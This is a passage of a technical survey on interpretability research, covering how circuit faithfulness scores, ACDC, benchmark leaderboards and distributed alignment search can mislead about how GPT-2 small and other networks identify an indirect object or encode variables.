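The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the GPT-2 small circuit that Variengien later tested with causal scrubbing. The task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives something. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

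According to "Interpretability in the Wild", GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. The paper assigns these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

To find the heads, they worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces what a head sends to one chosen destination and leaves what it sends to other heads unchanged. The replacement activations came from versions of the sentence with three unrelated names and no repeats, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to".

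Patching the direct route from each head to the logits identified three late-layer heads that strongly favoured the correct name, and two that worked against it. The three helpful heads mostly attended to the correct name, so the researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, they calculated what each head would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five most favoured words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test provides evidence about the heads' role, which a faithfulness score can't.

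The researchers then looked for earlier heads that influence where these three attend, found four, and repeated the search for the heads that feed those four. They ended up with seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and pass on where |
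| Induction heads | Do the same job by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name-mover heads | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

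When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads had made up for the loss, and the researchers added the eight most influential of these to the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when only circuit *C* works normally and the other heads output their average activations on sentences with three unrelated names. Let *F*(*M*) be the average for the full model. The first criterion is faithfulness:

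|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which is where the often-quoted figure of 87% comes from.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough on its own. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. The second criterion, completeness, exposes the omission by removing the same set of components, *K*, from both the circuit and the model:

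|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every *K* in the circuit.

If *K* is the circuit's only route, removing it leaves the circuit empty, but the model still succeeds by its other route, so the gap is large.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when the researchers built *K* one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The paper acknowledges that the circuit is far from complete by this strictest version of the test.

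The third criterion, minimality, requires that every component *v* matters in at least one situation:

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| should be large for some *K*.

The test removes the set *K* because a redundant component may seem to have no effect until its substitute is removed. Every head passed, but the test was easy to pass. The researchers could choose a different *K* for each head, and some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

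Choosing between circuits by faithfulness alone can mean choosing the less complete one. In the same paper, the researchers also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and some others. Its gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so it scored as more faithful. But removing random sets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

The 87% also depends on parts of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. The ablations affected only attention heads, while the model's other main components, the MLP layers, ran as usual. Ablating all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task.

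One check in the paper doesn't rely on the score. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause it to make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something, and the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. This was a risky prediction in Popper's sense, and it came true. It supports the proposed rule more than the particular 26 heads, since other circuits could follow the same rule. Wang and colleagues add that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

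### Searching with the score that later judges the result

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for a circuit's connections. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs a set of prompts and an altered version of each in which the task doesn't arise. It then works as follows:

1. Start with the full network and go through its connections from the output back to the input.
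2. Replace what one connection carries with its activation on the altered prompt.
3. Measure how far the network's output has moved from the original, using the KL divergence. This number is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.
4. If removing the connection raised the divergence by less than a threshold, τ, leave it out permanently. Otherwise put it back.

One task used to test ACDC was completing sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This is encouraging, although published circuits are an imperfect standard for judging the results.

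Conmy and colleagues also compared search methods on another task, continuing repeated sequences, by the KL divergence of their circuits. ACDC keeps this quantity low as it searches. The divergence starts at 0 and each removal adds less than τ, so the final divergence on the search prompts is less than τ times the number of removed connections. A small enough threshold τ therefore guarantees a good score on those prompts, whatever the network's mechanism is.

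The researchers measured the divergence on prompts that the search had not used. This exposes a circuit that scores well because of quirks in the search prompts, like the ten attention heads in the earlier example.

A test on held-out prompts is still not fully independent of the search, because both use the same measure, the same way of replacing activations and the same kind of sentence. For example, when ACDC searched for the indirect-object circuit using the logit difference, it missed the negative name mover heads, because leaving them out makes the difference larger. A test on new sentences that also used the logit difference would not reveal the omission and might even give the circuit a higher score for it. When the search used the KL divergence instead, ACDC recovered the negative heads, but only at very small thresholds.

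Testing a circuit with a different measure from the one used to find it provides some independence. Conmy and colleagues found circuits using the KL divergence, then also scored them by how well they predicted the correct word, and the results looked very similar. The conclusion is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one measure, but both measures depend on the same replaced activations.

People who search for circuits by hand can run into the same problem. In the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers keep patching and removing components until they are satisfied. Redwood Research similarly revised its account of induction heads while watching the score.

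### How the choice of ablation changes the score

In 2024, two groups examined how much the published scores depended on how researchers measured them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices a researcher has to make, such as what to ablate and what to replace it with. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

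They then rescored the indirect-object circuit using different ablation methods. The score rose substantially when they ablated the connections outside the circuit rather than whole heads. It fell when they replaced activations with ones from another sentence rather than with averages, and when they ablated heads at every word rather than leaving each head intact at the words where it has a role in the explanation. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, with separate connections and specific word positions, had a median score well above 100%.

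Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower score for their circuit.

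When the averages come first, the errors in this example cancel, as they can in causal scrubbing, and the circuit scores 100% without matching the model on either sentence. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between individual sentences for the real circuit, including a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. (A percentage can become this large when the full model's difference is close to zero.)

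Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings are known. At each position in a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit when researchers replace its activation with zeros, which destroys this information, but not when they replace it with the activation from another input, which changes nothing.

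The same applies to the indirect-object circuit. Average activations can preserve the information that the next word should be a name, in which case the circuit only has to select the right one. If a researcher uses zeros, the circuit also has to determine that a name comes next. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but a score of 87% on the easier one doesn't imply that the circuit can do the harder one. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher also specifies the ablation and the measure.

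### Formal tests of six published circuits

The other group, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
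- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers added random connections to the circuit and measured the effect of taking them out again.

They applied the tests to two circuits in networks compiled from programs and to four that researchers had found in trained models:

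| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing descriptions of Python functions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The passes in the first row show that the tests don't reject everything, but the failures vary in seriousness. The equivalence test would reject a circuit that does very slightly worse than the model on every prompt, because the circuit would never outperform it, yet would pass one that does much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half. The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little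 effect on faithfulness.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant evidence against the circuit. With few prompts or a weak test, a false circuit could pass easily. The rate at which false circuits pass is *f* from the earlier discussion of circular tests, and Shi and colleagues note that they didn't measure it for these two tests.

The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so chance does not explain their scores. But random circuits are what Rubinov calls strawman models.

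Shi and colleagues also tested whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating other parts of the model. When they replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the indirect-object or later-year circuit. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros. They concluded that damage from ablation isn't enough on its own to judge a circuit.

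### Pairs of circuits that two measures rank differently

A score that shifts with the method could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of containing more of the model. They measured each circuit in two ways:

- *F*, the faithfulness score, is the negative of the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output probabilities, averaged over 100 prompts. Higher is better.
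- *Q* is the share of answers on another 100 prompts on which the circuit agrees with the full model. (For the later-year task, it is the share of answers that are valid.)

In each pair, they called the circuit with the higher *Q* the better one, *B*, and the other the worse one, *W*. The score misranks the pair if

*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *F*(*W*) > *F*(*B*).

They ran four automated search methods, including ACDC, on four tasks in pretrained language models and compared pairs of circuits that the same method found for the same task. With replacement activations from other prompts, *F* misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the search method. Choosing at random would misrank about half, apart from ties, so *F* is informative, but it often disagrees with *Q*.

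To calculate *Q*, the researchers also ablate everything outside the circuit, using activations from other prompts. The finding therefore shows that two intervention measures give conflicting results, but not that either misrepresents the model's mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism the model actually uses.

When *Q* and *F* disagree, *Q* may not be the better guide. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 99% and 1%. Under *Q*, the first circuit is wrong because its answer differs from the model's, and the second is right. But the first circuit's probabilities are almost identical to the model's, with a KL divergence of 0.0008, compared with 1.57 for the second. On this prompt, the circuit with the better *F* score seems more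 faithful.

Most of the disagreements were also small. Among the 959 misranked pairs counted in the 13.2% to 24.4%, the median difference in *Q* was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs differed by 5 points or more. The researchers ran each of the 100 prompts with three different sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is a difference of two answers in 300. A different sample of prompts could easily reverse the order of some of these pairs.

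The differences were much larger when the researchers calculated *F* with zeros but left *Q* unchanged. In a separate experiment, they made rival circuits by replacing some of a published circuit's components. On the later-year task, switching to zeros raised the share of misranked pairs from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the average loss in *Q* among those pairs was about 26 points.

The experiment came closest to a known truth in ten small networks with specified mechanisms, where the researchers could compare the known circuit with altered versions of it. When ablation used activations from other prompts, *F* misranked at most 9.3% of these pairs on any task, and the average loss in *Q* was at most 0.34 points. When ablation used zeros, *F* misranked 72% of the pairs on one task, with an average loss of 61 points. An altered circuit that scores higher than the known mechanism while getting most answers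 wrong is strong evidence against ablation with zeros, at least in that network.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and this may disrupt one circuit more than another for reasons unrelated to how the intact model works. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the search results. *F* had misranked each pair on both sets of prompts, and the two circuits' *Q* differed by at least half a point. They then restored the model's original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a selection of signals that made *F* rank the pair correctly on both sets of prompts.

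This confirms that the ranking depends on the signals around the circuit. It is weaker evidence that restoring the original signals corrects the ranking, because the researchers tried up to 50 selections for each pair. If restoring signals reshuffled the rankings at random, so that each circuit came out ahead about half the time, 50 attempts would nearly always include a success. That success might well carry over to the second set of prompts, because the circuits and the restored connections would be the same. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking.

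### Standard conditions and valid error bars

To compare search methods, researchers must measure circuits in the same way. MIB fixes the tasks, the models, the altered version of each prompt and how the data is split. Anyone can submit circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set. For the indirect-object task, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so it is a stronger check than new combinations of familiar names would be.

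Mueller and colleagues also separate two goals that earlier scores had mixed up. One score rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, the circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so it also rewards including components that hurt the model's performance. This distance is the average gap between the faithfulness score and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. Averaging over many sizes prevents a method from gaining from a lucky choice of threshold.

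A standard test can still favour methods that resemble it. MIB's tests replace activations with ones from altered prompts. Attribution patching, a search method, quickly approximates how much each connection matters. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it achieved a distance of 0.03 (lower is better) when its search used activations from altered prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations, while random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected the first version to do better, partly because its search was more like the test.

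They also trained a model to perform the same task with a known circuit, to check how well each method separated the true connections from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, attribution patching scored 0.73 with activations from altered prompts and 0.78 with averages, so altered prompts no longer had the advantage. The slower method of patching each connection individually had the best distance on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit. Results from one trained model aren't conclusive, and the slower method may have scored worse because it used fewer examples. Even so, a high leaderboard position doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections.

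Another weakness is that researchers often report a score without saying how uncertain it is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this by first requiring the researcher to state which inputs and interventions the score is supposed to cover. The method then estimates the average score over that population and puts a confidence interval around it.

For scores between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives a 95% interval that extends

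√(ln 40 / 2*n*)

on either side of the average after *n* trials, or about 0.03 after 2,000. This is valid only if the researcher chose *n* in advance. If she keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, she will overstate the score too often. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often she checks. The simplest kind is wider, at about 0.07 after 2,000 trials. A more efficient kind takes advantage of scores that vary little, and in tests on indirect-object circuits it extended only about 0.005 either way. The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, and reweights the results so that the average still refers to the original population.

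These intervals show whether a difference between two circuits is larger than chance would produce, but not whether the score measures the right thing. Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads by running GPT-2 small on an altered sentence, restoring the circuit's original activations, and measuring how much of the logit difference came back. Every circuit recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%. The smallest contained only the three name movers, and 110 trials were enough to certify that it recovers at least 90%. According to Wang and colleagues, the name movers only copy a name that other heads have selected, so this circuit leaves out most of the mechanism. It still scores high because the name movers' restored activations already contain the result of that selection.

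The choice of interventions can matter more than the statistical uncertainty. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped some of those units' activations between images, in both the original and the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. More trials would narrow the confidence interval around each figure, but they wouldn't close the gap between the figures or establish which swap rate is the right test of the simplified network.

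## Interventions along learned directions

A circuit consists of whole components, but a network may spread a variable over many units that also have other uses. Patching a whole layer then replaces the variable along with everything else in the activation. To test a narrower claim, researchers patch a direction, which is a weighted combination of the activation's numbers. They often find the direction by training it to change the network's answer and then cite the changed answer as evidence that the direction represents the variable.

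### How distributed alignment search finds a direction

If an activation has two numbers, we can draw it as a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction as an arrow of length 1, *v*. The activation's projection on *v* is its position along the arrow, which we get by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. To patch along *v*, a researcher gives the activation from one run (the base) the projection it has in another run (the source). She leaves it unchanged at right angles to *v*:

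patched activation = base + (source projection − base projection) × *v*

Suppose the base activation is (1, 2), the source activation is (5, 4), and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The projections onto *v* are 2.2 and 6.2, so the patch adds 4 × *v* to the base activation and gives (3.4, 5.2). The second coordinate is larger than in either run, so a patch along a direction can create an activation unlike any that the network normally produces.

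Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, chooses *v* by training:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm with a variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence.
2. For each pair of inputs, she works out what the algorithm would answer if that variable had its value from the source and everything else came from the base.
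3. She patches along a random direction and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's.
4. She adjusts the direction in many small steps to bring the two closer, without changing the network itself.
5. On new pairs, she counts how often they agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The method can also train several directions at once. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns how many to use, which researchers previously had to find by trial. DAS keeps the directions at right angles to one another, which limits the possible alignment maps. (The next section covers what happens without such limits.)

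DAS may be circular because it trains for the same effect that is then used as evidence. It searches for a direction that makes the network give the algorithm's answers, and a high IIA means that it found one. Testing on new pairs shows that the direction doesn't depend on particular names or sentences. But a direction that changes the answer through a pathway the network never uses on its own may do so just as reliably on new pairs.

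Even a perfect score may not show which variable a representation encodes. In the original paper, DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word's meaning entails another's, as "dog" entails "animal". But further analysis broke this representation down into parts that encoded the identities of the words.

### A mixture that imitates the working unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network in which DAS could go wrong. The network takes a number *x* and returns it unchanged, using three hidden units:

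- The first unit copies *x*, but the output gives it a weight of 0.
- The second unit is always 0, but the output gives it a weight of 2.
- The third unit copies *x*, and the output gives it a weight of 1.

The output is therefore 0 × *x* + 2 × 0 + 1 × *x* = *x*, and only the third unit carries the number through the network. The first is disconnected, because changing it has no effect. The second is dormant, because it never varies on real inputs but would change the output if it did.

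Now let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5:

| What the patch replaces | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

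The mixture is the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The two runs differ along this direction only because their first units differ by 4. The patch splits that difference between the first two units, adding 2 to each. The second unit, which is normally 0, becomes 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit still holds the old input.

Intervening on the mixture produces the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%, the same as the third unit's. The mixture correlates with the input because of one unit and affects the output because of another, though neither unit carries information from the input to the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

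### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small has to name Mary rather than John. In the circuit Wang and colleagues described, S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal that depends mainly on whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the circuit.

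The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They took each patch from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so it should make the model choose the wrong name. They then measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100% the two logits are equal, and a negative figure means that the patch increased the difference.

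| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Share of answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

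Intervening along a single direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, while replacing the whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. The test sentences used different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences, so the direction was not simply overfitted to its training pairs.

Three further checks supported the diagnosis. The MLP condenses 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't reach its output. In the first check, removing the part of the direction that doesn't reach the output reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The same kind of removal made much less difference for the residual-stream direction.

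Second, they examined the direction's two parts on ordinary sentences. The disconnected part clearly separated the two name orders, while the part that affects the output barely did. In this respect, the two parts resembled the first two units of the small network.

Third, they trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The random layer had learned nothing about names, yet DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is the most informative check, since it suggests that the direction exists because the layer lies between heads that send the signal and heads that read it. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect similar directions in many MLP layers. They recommend using DAS on the residual stream, where a patch is less likely to rely on a disconnected part, and checking the result with other methods.

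### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check for a disconnected part can also reject a correct explanation. In the small network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the input. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), so we can split the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the first part alone changes it only to 1.8. The correct direction therefore counts as an illusion under this check, because only 20% of its effect remains.

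The figure of 20% assumes that we leave the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length, which is less than 1. If we stretch it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 and nothing is lost. (Wu and colleagues noticed that the original code does this stretching but expected it to make the loss larger.) The check is still unreliable in this network, because the illusory mixture also passes with stretching. Without stretching, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect, so it looks better than the real unit. The check is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output responds to 768 dimensions rather than one.

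Wu and colleagues also argue that the mixture is part of a second, equally valid description of the network. If we rotate the axes so that the mixture becomes one of them, the network computes

*x* − *x* + *x* = *x*

The mixture carries the first *x*, another direction carries the −*x* that cancels it, and the third unit carries the last *x*. Patching the mixture changes only the first term, so the sum becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this view, DAS reveals something real about how the network distributes information. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the roles in their small network depend on the choice of axes. They had also argued that in a language model, such cancellation would have to occur in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, which they find implausible.

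In their reply, Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 result. The model does the task with about 91% accuracy, but the MLP direction achieved an IIA of only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They warn that the percentage fall in the logit difference can be misleading. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half of the difference without changing any answers.

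That warning applies less here, because the patch removed about 1.5 of the model's average logit difference of about 3.3, which is not a tiny amount. A single component also often has a low IIA when several components perform a function together. When Wu and colleagues tested the heads of layer 8 one at a time, every head had an IIA of 0%, although together they carried the information about name order.

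Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also trained directions that made a larger model, GPT2-XL, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction could succeed by matching the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and it might not work for any other fact.

The two groups obtained similar measurements in GPT-2 small, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree mainly about what a direction has to do to count as part of the mechanism. The 46.7% supports the claim that a patch in the MLP can change the answer, but the −8% and the result with the random layer count against the claim that the model normally uses this layer to choose the name.

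### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

In the small network, the patch worked by giving the second unit a value it never has on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found abnormal activations from many interventions, including DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and patches that add the average difference between two groups. This is hard to avoid because combining coordinates from two normal activations can produce an abnormal one. If normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

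Some of these departures are harmless. An abnormal value may have no effect if later layers ignore the change or respond only to whether the value is positive. A departure is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of that kind, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway.

They give an example with two classes, A and B, in which a positive score means A. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B activation gives it a score of 0.5, so the patch appears to succeed. But the whole score comes from a unit that is 0 on every normal A and B input. In an extended version of the network, the same patch can also produce a third answer, C, in contexts where the network would not normally give it, and a researcher who never tried those contexts would miss the change.

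Whether a departure from normal activations is harmful depends on the claim. A patch that works through a hidden pathway can show that the network is capable of some behaviour, but not how the network normally produces it. Grant and colleagues propose training DAS to keep patched activations close to normal activations with the same variable values. In one language-model experiment, this reduced the departures without lowering IIA. They caution that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and offer no general method for detecting harmful departures.

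Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often DAS uses such a pathway when one is available. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the study, so they didn't change the models' normal behaviour. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them.

When the task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, for three of the four kinds of pathway. When the task was to choose "is" or "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 17% to 76% in the larger models. The pathways were designed to be easy to exploit, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary networks.

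The distance between a patched activation and the nearest normal one didn't identify patches that succeeded by the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, these patches tended to be closer to normal activations than patches that succeeded by the right mechanism. A better test restricted every later unit to its normal range and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. In unmodified models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions, but that low rate is evidence only against pathways that push individual units out of range. When Liu and Chen planted pathways in which only the combination of values was abnormal, the test flagged at most 2.6% of the successes by the wrong mechanism.

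### How a part can have a larger effect than the whole

The MLP direction is an extreme case of a common pattern. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by how strongly their interventions change a model's output, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score for replacing the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that DAS can have a larger effect without isolating a variable more cleanly.

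Their analysis starts with the gradient, a list of how much the output changes when each number in the activation rises slightly. To first order, meaning that these rates stay constant during the patch, the effect of replacing the whole activation is the gradient multiplied by the change, number by number, and summed. Suppose the gradient is (1, −1) and the change between the two runs is (3, 2):

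| What the patch replaces | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 1 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 1 |
| First number only | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Second number only | (−1) × 2 = −2 |

Patching the first number alone has three times the effect of patching the whole activation, because it leaves out the −2. For any set of directions at right angles that together cover the activation, the separate effects add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest move the output in the opposite direction.

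The largest effect that any single direction can have is

½ × (whole effect + length of gradient × length of change)

In the example, this is ½ × (1 + √2 × √13), or about 3.05. The best direction lies halfway between the gradient and the change. Like the illusory direction, it combines what the output responds to with what differs between the runs.

For the last activation before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz could predict the size of the possible excess before training anything. When the whole effect is positive and the gradient always points the same way, the largest effect of one direction, as a multiple of the whole, is

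½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change. At 0° the multiple is 1, so no excess is possible. The median angle across their two-answer tasks was 79.7°, which gives a multiple of about 3.3.

### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a measure of error that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. Training therefore continues to favor a larger effect even after the patch has matched the effect of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error, which is smallest when the patch has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input.

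Directions were trained with cross-entropy and with squared error, from the same random starting directions, in fourteen models, for a total of 1,168 combinations of model and task. At the last activation, replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Cross-entropy produced a larger effect than this full replacement in 1,103 of the combinations, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the full effect. With squared error, the effect was typically within a few percent of the full effect. The network, data and starting directions were the same, so most of the excess must come from the objective.

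Testing on new examples generally didn't remove the excess. On new templates for the two-name version of the indirect-object task, DAS still exceeded the whole in all 13 cases, so held-out data doesn't solve the circularity.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching a DAS direction with replacing the whole activation at 18,221 sites inside six small models, where a site is one layer at one part of the sentence. Patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B read a film review containing the verb "cherished", replacing the whole activation at that verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while patching the DAS direction had 86%.

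At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though replacing the whole activation had no significant positive effect. The median effect of DAS at these sites was 4% of the effect of changing the input. Much of the excess effect depended on attention, because patching along a learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched word. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess, compared with about 10% of the effect of replacing whole activations.

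Using the effect of the whole activation at each site as the target for the squared error removed most of the excess there too. But the agreement is partly circular, because the directions were trained to have that effect. The average difference between two groups of activations is a better comparison because it involves no training on the output. Outside the indirect-object task, its effect was also close to that of the whole activation.

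### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting every learned effect alongside whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at the same site and learns nothing. Their check has three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is above 1, don't count the excess as stronger evidence about the site.
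3. If the reference shows no positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention held fixed. This check takes little compute, at most five runs of the model per test pair, and a direction with a perfect IIA can still fail it.

In GPT-2 small, the MLP direction fails the check at the third step because its effect is 46.7% and the reference is −8%. The residual-stream direction also exceeds its reference (140.7% against 123.6%), but Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for that direction. An effect larger than the reference is therefore a reason to discount part of the effect rather than to reject the direction.

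A direction can also match the reference and still be wrong. In the three-unit network, replacing the whole activation changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does patching the illusory mixture. The ratio of the two effects is 1, so the check can't distinguish the mixture from the unit that carries the input.

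## Mathematical results on how many explanations pass the same test

In 2025, two groups of researchers found that many different explanations can get a perfect score on the same test. One group proved this for searches without limits like those of distributed alignment search, which only allows directions at right angles to one another. The other listed every candidate explanation of networks small enough to search completely.

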